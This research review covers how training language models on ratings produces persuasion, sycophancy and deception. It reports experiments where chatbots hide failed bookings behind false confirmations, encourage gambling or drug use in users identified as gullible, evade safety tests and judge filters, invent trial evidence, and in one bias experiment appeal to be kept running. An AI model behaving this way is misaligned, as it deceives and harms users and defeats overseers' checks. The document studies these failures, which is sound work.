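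Some of these experiments use chatbots that argue for a political position. Others use sycophantic chatbots, which agree with their users and flatter them.

### Selecting replies that change minds

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 42,357 UK adults, many of whom took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models told to argue for it, and rated the statement again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved agreement by almost 12 points.

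The team also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion, rather than how much the person would approve of it. At each turn of a new conversation, the system generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The team did not use the scores to train the model that wrote the replies, so this was not full reinforcement learning.

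Selecting among candidate replies made two open models 2.3 points more persuasive, starting from an average effect of 7.3 points. The smaller one, with eight billion parameters, became at least as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for selection to make much difference.

### More claims, more of them false

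An AI fact-checker rated 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate as well:

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies with the reward model (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
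| Training on 9,270 persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling a model to use made-up information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, it made over 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share of claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive conditions, which moved opinions by 15.9 points, models made 22.5 claims per conversation. Roughly seven of these (30%) were inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation.

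The false claims do not seem to explain why people were persuaded. Asking a model for made-up information did not make it more persuasive, although this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims also had no extra effect once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims. Selection seems to have favoured replies with more claims, and the score did not penalise inaccurate claims.

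People were also poor at noticing the errors. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional fundraisers in 18,978 conversations. Participants then rated their conversation partners. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

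Ratings and persuasiveness fell together in one condition of this study, which limited the AI to messages as short and slow as a human debater's. The limit cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and made it 4.2 points less persuasive. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, and their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by 6. Training a model on such ratings would tend to reward long replies full of claims, which also change opinions most.

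In another experiment, 2,888 people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21p, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7p.

### Agreement that feels like good advice

In the persuasion experiments, the AI argued for a position the researchers had chosen, whereas a sycophantic chatbot supports the user's existing position and may leave the user more certain of it.

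Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read an AI reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 participants described a real past conflict and discussed it with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done.

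After the live chats, people whose chatbot had taken their side felt about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Both effects were larger in the imagined disputes. In messages to the other person, 50% of participants who received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

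Across the experiments, the same people rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to consult it again. Many described it as objective or fair.

Participants gave their ratings after reading the replies, which may help explain the result. If a chatbot convinces someone that they behaved well, they have a reason to think it gave good advice. The experiments cannot separate this effect from the pleasure of being agreed with. In the live chats, it's also unclear who was at fault, so feeling more in the right was not necessarily a mistake. The imagined disputes are more informative on this point because the Reddit verdicts provide a rough outside standard.

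Ratings did not always reflect influence. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues showed participants identical replies, telling some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Participants rated the replies higher when told that a person had written them, but the label made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. A developer who saw the lower ratings for the AI might wrongly conclude that people were discounting its advice.

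### Neutral chatbots and ordinary decisions

Cheng and colleagues compared agreeable replies with critical ones, so some of the difference may come from the critical replies. They did not include a neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. The neutral chatbot offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a second AI step removed any validating language from its replies. In one test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more than a conversation with the neutral one did. It also didn't make them worse at considering that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues measured different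 outcomes, so the findings don't contradict each other, but these results suggest that agreement alone may have less effect than Cheng and colleagues' results imply.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested the effects of repeated use. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal problems over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot rated it as more helpful and more understanding than users of the neutral one did. They also became almost as willing to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. Their satisfaction with their social lives was slightly lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, though they spent no less time with other people. The researchers found no difference in intellectual humility.

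In a separate test, 500 people tried all three chatbots and chose one to continue with. Of the participants, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

The strongest evidence against a general harmful effect comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 people ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that included investing, estimating taxes and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in that leaning, or decided without a chatbot.

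The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Even so, it reduced the gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions by about a fifth. It also made answers more accurate on tasks that had a correct one. It probably had both effects because it told people things they had overlooked as well as flattering them. Of 249 experts in the field whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would instead push people further apart.

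With the more sycophantic chatbot, the share of supportive considerations rose to 77% and the moderating effect disappeared, though people did not become more extreme than those who had no chatbot. It made participants more certain of their decisions than the ordinary chatbot did, but seemed to improve their accuracy less. They also rated it slightly less useful, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale.

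Cheng and colleagues found that more agreement earned better ratings, but they compared support with criticism. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one, which may explain why the two results appear to conflict. Ratings may rise with agreement up to a point and then level off or fall. The subject probably matters as well, since people estimating a tax bill need information, while people describing a quarrel may also want reassurance. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could have stronger effects on decisions closely tied to a person's identity or self-image.

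Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. They concluded that people's preference for sycophantic AI and "blindness to" it could create echo chambers (quoted in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*). However, Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard chatbots did not change political attitudes in those experiments, while chatbots explicitly instructed to be sycophantic, or the opposite, sometimes did.

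### Would training on ratings find these effects?

In the sycophancy experiments, the researchers changed the chatbots' instructions to make them more or less agreeable, then measured the effects on participants. They did not use participants' ratings to train a model. Cheng and colleagues think that training for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic, but their experiments with people do not test this. Those experiments show that a model could earn higher ratings by behaving in a way that also distorts people's judgment.

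Training might raise ratings by some means other than sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann ran each of their chatbots on both GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2. Participants rated the newer model 0.18 points more useful, a much larger difference than sycophancy made, and it moderated their choices at least as much as GPT-4o did. When better information is the easiest way to please people, training on their ratings may mostly improve the information.

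The experiment with a reward model for political persuasion comes closer to testing what optimisation does, because the model selected replies by how much it predicted they would change people's opinions. Even with a simple form of selection, the chosen replies were more persuasive and less accurate. But the model predicted opinion change rather than ratings, so the result does not show that selecting for high ratings would have the same effect.

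These studies also report group averages. On average, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot gave higher ratings and felt more in the right, but the people who changed most were not necessarily the ones who gave the highest ratings. The three-week study offers some evidence that individuals' reactions are linked, because feeling understood by the chatbot statistically accounted for 59% of the sycophantic chatbot's effect on where people wanted to seek advice. Ibrahim and colleagues did not vary that feeling independently, so it may not be the cause.

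### How long the influence lasts

Most of the persuasive effect fades, though not quickly. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the 2026 experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

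Developers who collect ratings straight after a conversation record people's reactions while its influence is near its strongest. A user may change their mind months later, but the rating stays in the training data. Regular users may also have another conversation before the effect of the last one has worn off. In the three-week study, the shift towards seeking advice from the sycophantic chatbot appeared early and persisted throughout, while participants felt increasingly understood by it. Cheng and colleagues measured people only after a single interaction, so their results do not show how long the unwillingness to apologise lasts.

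### Whether paid participants behave like users

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were recruited and paid through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. They resemble annotators more than users. In the persuasion studies, the researchers also chose the topic and the AI's side. Participants in the 2025 experiments had to complete only two turns to be paid but averaged seven, so the conversations seem to have held their attention. It is less clear how many people would choose to debate public policy with a chatbot for nine minutes outside a study.

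Paid participants may also report the change of opinion they think researchers want. This cannot easily explain effects still detectable months later, or donations of real money, even if the money came from a bonus.

For sycophancy, the direction of any bias is harder to judge. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, because agreement would matter most there. Everyday conversations probably give a sycophantic chatbot fewer chances to do harm. But in everyday use, people bring ongoing problems and can return to the chatbot whenever they want reassurance. Experience with AI may offer some protection, since the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment had a stronger moderating effect on people who used AI at least once a week.

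## Experiments with simulated raters

In the studies of persuasion and sycophancy, researchers did not train a chatbot on people's reactions over many rounds to see what it would learn. Doing so would require new ratings for every round, and a chatbot that learned to exploit its raters would harm them. It would be unethical to give people with a gambling problem a chatbot trained on their approval to see whether it learns to encourage their gambling.

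Researchers therefore often use a second language model as the rater. They describe a person to this model, show it a conversation, and ask how that person would reply or rate it. This harms no one, the ratings are cheap, and the researchers know the simulated person's weaknesses because they wrote them.

### How simulated users differ from people

Simulations do not fully reproduce how people behave. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 451 people to play customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks, all dealing with the same AI agent. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. On a scale of resemblance from 0 to 100, the best simulator scored 76.0, while one group of people compared with another scored 92.7.

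Simulated customers were easier to deal with than people. They gave more information at once and used less accusatory language. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people but up to 77.8% with general-purpose simulators. GPT-5.1's ratings of the agent were higher than people's, by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall performance, although it was slightly stricter about whether the task was done. In a small test, a prompt that described how real customers behave made one simulator less lifelike overall.

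A simulated rater who seldom objects may be easier to mislead than a person, so simulations could exaggerate how quickly a model learns to mislead. The researchers also write the rater's weakness into the instructions, so the results can show what training does to a model when some raters have that weakness, but not how common it is. Zhou and colleagues studied only customer service, with participants who were playing a part, so the gap may be larger or smaller for a conversation about addiction.

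### Training on simulated thumbs

The main experiment of this kind is in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that was already safety-trained. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and another model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, then trained the chatbot on both sets with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. They repeated this with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

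This is online training in the sense used earlier, with simulated users in place of customers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, so the chatbot could not succeed by memorising a few of them. They belonged to four settings:

| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Describes a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft, and wants support for it | Encourage the urge, sometimes with practical advice |
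| Booking | Wants a ticket and dislikes errors | Hide the failed booking |
| Advice on an action | Is unsure about trying something harmful, and enjoys it if they do | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their views, and prefers agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The original chatbot behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, apart from some in the advice setting. The training method relied only on random variation between replies to find new behaviour. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

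### The booking that failed

In one of the booking conversations, a user wants three tickets to the musical *Hamilton* as an anniversary surprise for their parents. After getting the date and theatre from the user, the assistant sends a request to the booking system, which returns an error because it cannot reach its database. The user sees neither the request nor the error. The assistant then writes a reply, and the simulated user rates it.

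An honest reply tends to get a low rating, because the simulated user's instructions include the sentence "The user doesn't like errors." During training, the assistant learned several ways to avoid that rating. It could say that the booking had succeeded, cast doubt on the plan (for example, by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather), or ask for more details as if it had not yet tried to book.

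The assistant's instructions made these tricks easy to find. It was told to give users a great experience and handle errors gracefully, and that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one. But it was also forbidden to give any ticket details that had not come from a successful request, so the false confirmations broke an explicit rule.

This resembles the CUDA example, in which an agent hides a failed installation from the log. That agent could only suppress a line, but the booking assistant writes the whole report, a case Lang and colleagues left out of their model. The trained chatbot earns higher ratings than the original by increasing the user's overestimate of what happened, which is deceptive inflation. The rating also misses later consequences of the false belief, since the family may arrive at the theatre without tickets after the thumbs up is already in the training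 data.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a booking tool that fails every time is unrealistic. Constant failure gave the chatbot far more practice at hiding errors than it would get in a real product. But the chatbot would have an incentive to hide errors even if requests rarely failed. The simulated user cannot check the booking or remember earlier ones, so after any failed request a false confirmation would earn a higher rating than the truth. Real customers eventually find out, and their complaints could reach the developer. Whether that happens in time to affect training depends on how the company collects feedback.

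### Changing what the user does

In the advice setting, the chatbot can raise its rating by influencing the user's life outside the conversation. One simulated user feels stressed at work and wonders whether online bingo would be a safe way to relax. Others are considering smoking for the first time or skipping their medication. After the chatbot's first reply, another model estimates the probability that the user will go ahead, and the simulation picks the outcome at random using that probability. The user then tells the chatbot what they did and how it felt.

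Williams and colleagues set up the simulation so that users who took the harmful action enjoyed it, which tended to raise their ratings of the chatbot's next reply. The chatbot learned to omit the risks, and many more users took the action.

Within the simulation, the bingo player knows what happened and did enjoy it. The chatbot has changed the player's circumstances and mood, and the rating accurately reflects that change, much as in the framework of Carroll and colleagues.

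Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for harmful choices to lead to higher ratings later in the conversation. But they argue that some people do enjoy such choices at first, and that a chatbot that could recognise those people would need to encourage only them.

Carroll and colleagues' framework also predicts that influence yields more reward over longer periods. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method, so the prediction remains untested.

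### Finding the few who can be won over

Most people who tell a therapist about a gambling problem probably do not want encouragement to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users rated a reply highly if it supported their urge, and the others rated it highly if it told them to resist. Before each conversation, the chatbot received notes on the user's background, which suggested that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

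Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The ratings favour this because a chatbot can please every user only by telling the two groups apart. Encouraging everyone would displease 98 users out of 100, whereas encouraging no one would still displease the other two.

The researchers worried that a word like "gullible" made the task too easy, so they tried other clues, this time with equal numbers of gameable and other users. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target users faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had prompted it to be careful. In another version, there were no notes and both groups began with the same messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart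 only by how they continued. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

A model trained on annotators' ratings has less opportunity to tailor its tricks to individual raters. It usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Customers reveal much more about themselves, and some products store that information.

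Targeting also makes the harm hard to detect. After training with 2% gameable users, the chatbot's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity matched those of the original. The tests contain none of the clues that set off the harmful behaviour.

Williams and colleagues use the 2% result to answer doubts about realism. They admit that their simulated ratings do not represent typical users in every setting, but argue that a small minority is enough. This argument is sound but limited, because their minority was unusually easy to learn from. Its members all wanted the same thing and could be reliably identified from the notes. Real people who are open to bad advice vary more and are harder to recognise, so the experiment does not establish how small a group a model could learn to pick out in real training.

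### Safety data and a judge

Developers would not normally train on raw user ratings alone, so the researchers tested two precautions. The first was to mix in public data on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Even when this made up 75% of the training data, the therapy chatbot remained almost as harmful, but it scored better on the public safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

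As a second precaution, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it classified as harmful before training. They gave it a short instruction, a long list of principles, or a five-point scale with a strict limit, and also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every setting.

In the booking setting, the judge could see the error, which the user could not, and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. Filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead. For example, one user had mentioned being nervous about monkeys at the temples in Bali. When asked to write out a plan before replying, the chatbot planned to suggest other dates or destinations with less risk of meeting monkeys, and left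 out the failed flight search. The judge often let such replies through, perhaps because each could pass for ordinary travel advice.

In the therapy and political settings, the judge easily recognised harmful conversations and removed most of them. The chatbot trained only on borderline examples that had passed the filter, but it later produced replies the judge would have rejected. A filter can therefore classify nearly every example correctly and still fail to prevent harmful replies.

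The written plans give some insight into how the chatbot reached its answers. In one booking case, the chatbot wrote in its plan that mentioning the error would not be helpful. The therapy chatbot nearly always described its encouragement as good for the user, even when it was recommending methamphetamine. Williams and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", but caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer. They also used an extreme prompt that pressed the model to keep questioning its motives, so the plans are weak evidence of intent.

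Williams and colleagues say they used no real users because of the cost and the ethical problems. They say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to measure how often it does. They also cite Wen and colleagues' study of human judges as support, though later criticism of that study's reading task weakens this support.

### Rewarding persuasion alone

Developers may also want a model to persuade, for instance when it negotiates a price. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied training in which the reward is the change in a listener's belief rather than a rating of the argument's quality. The listener's belief is therefore both what the model tries to change and the measurement that determines its reward.

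They used records of 1,221 trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from between 1674 and 1913. The "sender", a language model playing the prosecutor, has a file of evidence. The "receiver", a larger model playing a juror, cannot see the file. The sender makes three arguments, and after each one the juror states the probability that the defendant is guilty. If $\mu_0$ is the juror's initial probability and $\mu_3$ the final one, the reward is

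$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0$$

plus a small bonus for using the correct format. Some jurors were neutral and started at 50%. Others were stubborn and started at 10%, so the largest possible shift was 0.9.

Against stubborn jurors, 100 steps of training raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for a four-billion-parameter sender and from 0.37 to 0.86 for an eight-billion-parameter one. The number of invented facts per trial rose from about one to more than six, despite instructions to be honest. In a theft case, the trained sender cited a handwritten note and a surveillance video from a pub. Neither was in the file, and the trial took place before 1914, when surveillance video did not exist. Senders trained on these trials also invented more facts when selling houses or giving nutrition advice.

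The juror was easy to deceive. Its instructions stated that the prosecutor might withhold evidence, but that any evidence revealed was "always true". A juror who accepts this and cannot see the file has no reason to discount an invented witness, and no defence lawyer was present to object. This may explain why Wei and colleagues found false information among the tactics most strongly associated with large shifts in belief, while Hackenburg and colleagues, working with real people, found that false claims added nothing to persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. However, Wei and colleagues did not make that adjustment. They found that logical argument was also associated with larger shifts. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest methods, so training could reinforce either.

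Some of the inventions may not have been deliberate. When the researchers asked senders whether particular invented claims were true, later versions accepted more of them than earlier versions. The senders also made more mistakes when asked during a trial than outside one. Training had apparently made them worse at distinguishing the file's contents from their own additions.

### Clean demonstrations and penalties

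Wei and colleagues tried to remove the senders' dishonesty while keeping them persuasive. They first gave the sender a list of 31 acceptable tactics and 11 forbidden ones, such as misrepresenting evidence or dictating the juror's belief. They then trained some senders on 614 complete arguments in which a judge model had found no forbidden tactic. When the arguments came from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the number of forbidden tactics per trial fell by 45% for the smaller sender and 16% for the larger one.

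Most of this improvement disappeared once training for persuasion began, although senders that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat more honest than the others. Senders sometimes listed the forbidden tactics correctly in their written reasoning and then used them in their arguments.

The effect of penalties lasted longer because they changed the reward. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden tactic the judge model found. After 200 steps without demonstrations, the number of such tactics had fallen by 55% to 57%. With demonstrations from GPT-5.4-mini, it had fallen by 72% for the smaller sender and 61% for the larger one. But the senders also improved less at persuading. Without demonstrations, the shift in belief grew by about 25%, compared with 76% and 132% for the senders trained on the outcome alone. With demonstrations, it grew by 31% for the smaller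 sender and 49% for the larger one.

Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics, such as telling the juror what probability to report. Invented and distorted evidence was harder to eliminate. Teaching the senders to recognise fabrications made their accuracy nearly perfect, but they used about as many forbidden tactics as before.

One language model played the juror, imposed the penalties and measured the results, so the senders may have learned partly to avoid detection by that model. This is less likely given that human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts in a sample of 30 trials that included penalised senders, though they were checking its answers rather than judging the trials independently. The results were similar when a different model played the juror. Wei and colleagues warn that all of these model jurors may respond differently from people.

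### When the better answer is also the biased one

Training on ratings can also go wrong when raters judge quality correctly. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model whose better answers also contained a bias, then applied ordinary preference training to it.

The main example of a bias was frequent use of the word "AI", which is harmless. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on two kinds of answer to requests containing the phrase "can you". One kind was accurate and safe and kept mentioning AI. The other did not mention AI and told the user to do something harmful without any warning. The trained model gave the first kind of answer to about 42% of such requests.

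GPT-4.1 then acted as the rater. For each of 5,120 prompts, it ranked four of the model's answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers kept the best and the worst as a pair. In 41.21% of pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. Yet when two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so it did not favor the word itself.

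The trouble starts when a reward model has to infer the reasons for these choices. Suppose an answer's score is the sum of a weight for quality, $w_q$, and a weight for mentioning AI, $w_b$. If the preferred answer has both features and the rejected one has neither, the choice formula gives

$$P(\text{preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_q + w_b)}}$$

The fit to these choices depends only on the sum of the weights, so a reward model with weights of 4 and 0 fits exactly as well as one with weights of 2 and 2. Both predict that raters will pick the better answer 98% of the time. Pairs in which neither answer mentions AI provide separate evidence about quality, and they made up over half of the data. The reward model still gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 76.9% of new pairs of similar answers, although the rater whose choices trained it preferred the one without.

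The researchers then trained the model further, using either PPO with this reward model or direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the pairs. With both methods, the share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 0.19 to 1.00. They also tried best-of-16 sampling, which generates 16 answers from the unchanged model and keeps the highest-scoring one. This raised the share from 0.20 to 0.60. Answer quality also improved, so a developer who monitored only quality would have judged the training a success.

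The preferred answers in this experiment really were more accurate and safer, and the rater could see the bias in them. But the ratings did not record the reason for each preference, because people report which answer they prefer but "never why", as a plain-language summary of *Alignment Tampering* puts it. The comparisons also seldom separated the bias from quality. In the hidden CUDA installation, by contrast, two different goals fit the ratings because the rater could not see what distinguished two events.

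A small survey tested whether people would make the same kind of choices as GPT-4.1. Twenty participants picked the best and worst of four answers for 50 prompts each. In 36.05% of the 993 usable results, only the best answer mentioned AI, and in 1.31% only the worst did. The participants' choices were therefore lopsided in the same way as GPT-4.1's, but the researchers did not train a model on them.

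### Two routes to the bias, and a control

Replacing the reward model did not solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues scored the same model's answers with four reward models that other teams had trained. When two answers were otherwise alike, all four usually gave the one without "AI" a higher score. Yet the more answers the researchers generated to choose from, the more often the highest-scoring one mentioned AI. This model's good answers were the ones that mentioned AI, so selecting for quality alone also selected for the bias.

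The team also tested the opposite combination, using the biased reward model to train two ordinary models with no such link in their answers. The share of answers mentioning AI rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. A biased reward model can therefore pass on its bias by itself, but the effect was much smaller.

To confirm that the link with quality was responsible, the researchers built two more versions of the model. Answers that mentioned AI were only slightly better than the rest in one version and about equally good in the other.

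| Link between quality and "AI" | Only the preferred answer mentions AI | Only the rejected answer mentions AI | Share mentioning AI, from one answer to best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 41.21% | 0.12% | 20% → 60% |
| Weak | 22.56% | 0.66% | 11.0% → 33.2% |
| Negligible | 5.74% | 9.21% | No increase |

The bias did not grow without the link, but it still tripled when the link was weak, because a comparison records a narrow win the same way as a clear one. The effect did not require the trigger phrase, and it also appeared with nine other biases, including promotion of Tesla or Coca-Cola, claims that women are superior to men, and appeals by the model to be kept running.

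The researchers repeatedly collected new rankings of the trained model's answers and retrained the reward model. By the fifth round, both answers mentioned AI in 64.5% of pairs, so the data favoured the word less strongly and the bias grew much more slowly, but the quality of the answers also improved more slowly.

Hahm and colleagues call the process "alignment tampering", though whether the name fits depends on how one defines tampering. They created the link between quality and bias themselves, using thousands of specially written answers, and they describe whether it would emerge naturally in standard training as an open question. They cite earlier work in which reward models trained to prefer true statements also showed a political leaning, so some such links may arise without anyone creating them.

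## Observations of deployed systems and real preference data

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) describes a user who told the chatbot he was going to stop taking his medication and received a reply that began, "I am so proud of you."

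In this case, the ratings came from real users, unlike in the experiments with simulated raters. OpenAI had just added these ratings to the training reward, and it published two accounts of what went wrong.

### Training and approving the update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT models with several reward signals at once, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including ones involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

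OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". An invented example shows how changes that are harmless on their own could combine in this way. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.3 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal counts half as much as the main one, the honest answer still wins, 1.15 to 1.05. Suppose another change then halves the honest answer's lead on the main signal, from 0.4 to 0.2. The honest answer would still win without the thumbs signal, but with both changes the flattering answer wins by 0.1, and training begins to favour it.

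Before release, automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the positive results from users.

The results of OpenAI's user trials were a weak check on the training. The trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up clicks by flattering people should do well in a trial that counts them.

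Accounts differ on how clearly staff warned the company. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. A *New York Times* investigation, as summarised by the technology news site The Decoder, found that the team responsible for the model's tone called a version labelled "HH" too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but that HH did best in user trials because people came back more often. In both accounts, favourable user data outweighed the staff's impressions.

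OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, usage data and feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. User feedback therefore helped expose a problem that it may also have helped cause. People who like one flattering reply may tire of flattery after many replies, and a click on a single reply cannot record that change.

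### What OpenAI established

OpenAI knows what it changed, what its tests showed and that the released model was more sycophantic, but it is less certain of the cause. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the shorter account published earlier that week, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". The longer account treats user feedback as one of several possible causes. It calls this an "early assessment" and says the thumbs data "likely" amplified the shift. It also says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

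Neither account gives the thumbs signal's weight, the number of clicks behind it, or any results from training the same update without it. The episode shows that a model trained partly on users' ratings became more flattering and that user trials did not reveal the problem, but not how much of the change came from the ratings.

OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction might reduce quick flattery, but a longer horizon can also reward slower forms of influence, according to the analysis by Carroll and colleagues.

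### Agreement in preference data

Researchers had long suspected that ratings reward flattery. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, using HH-RLHF, a public set of annotators' choices released by Anthropic. They then tested which features predicted those choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. Annotators also tended to prefer truthful answers.

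The team also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. A user stated the misconception, and the reward model scored different replies. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false reply higher 45% of the time.

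Crowdworkers also usually preferred a correction with an explanation to a false reply, but they too did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The mistakes were somebody else's, so the false replies did not flatter the crowdworkers. They had no internet access and probably found some of the false replies convincing. The replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had generated 4,096 for each misconception and used a reward model to pick the best.

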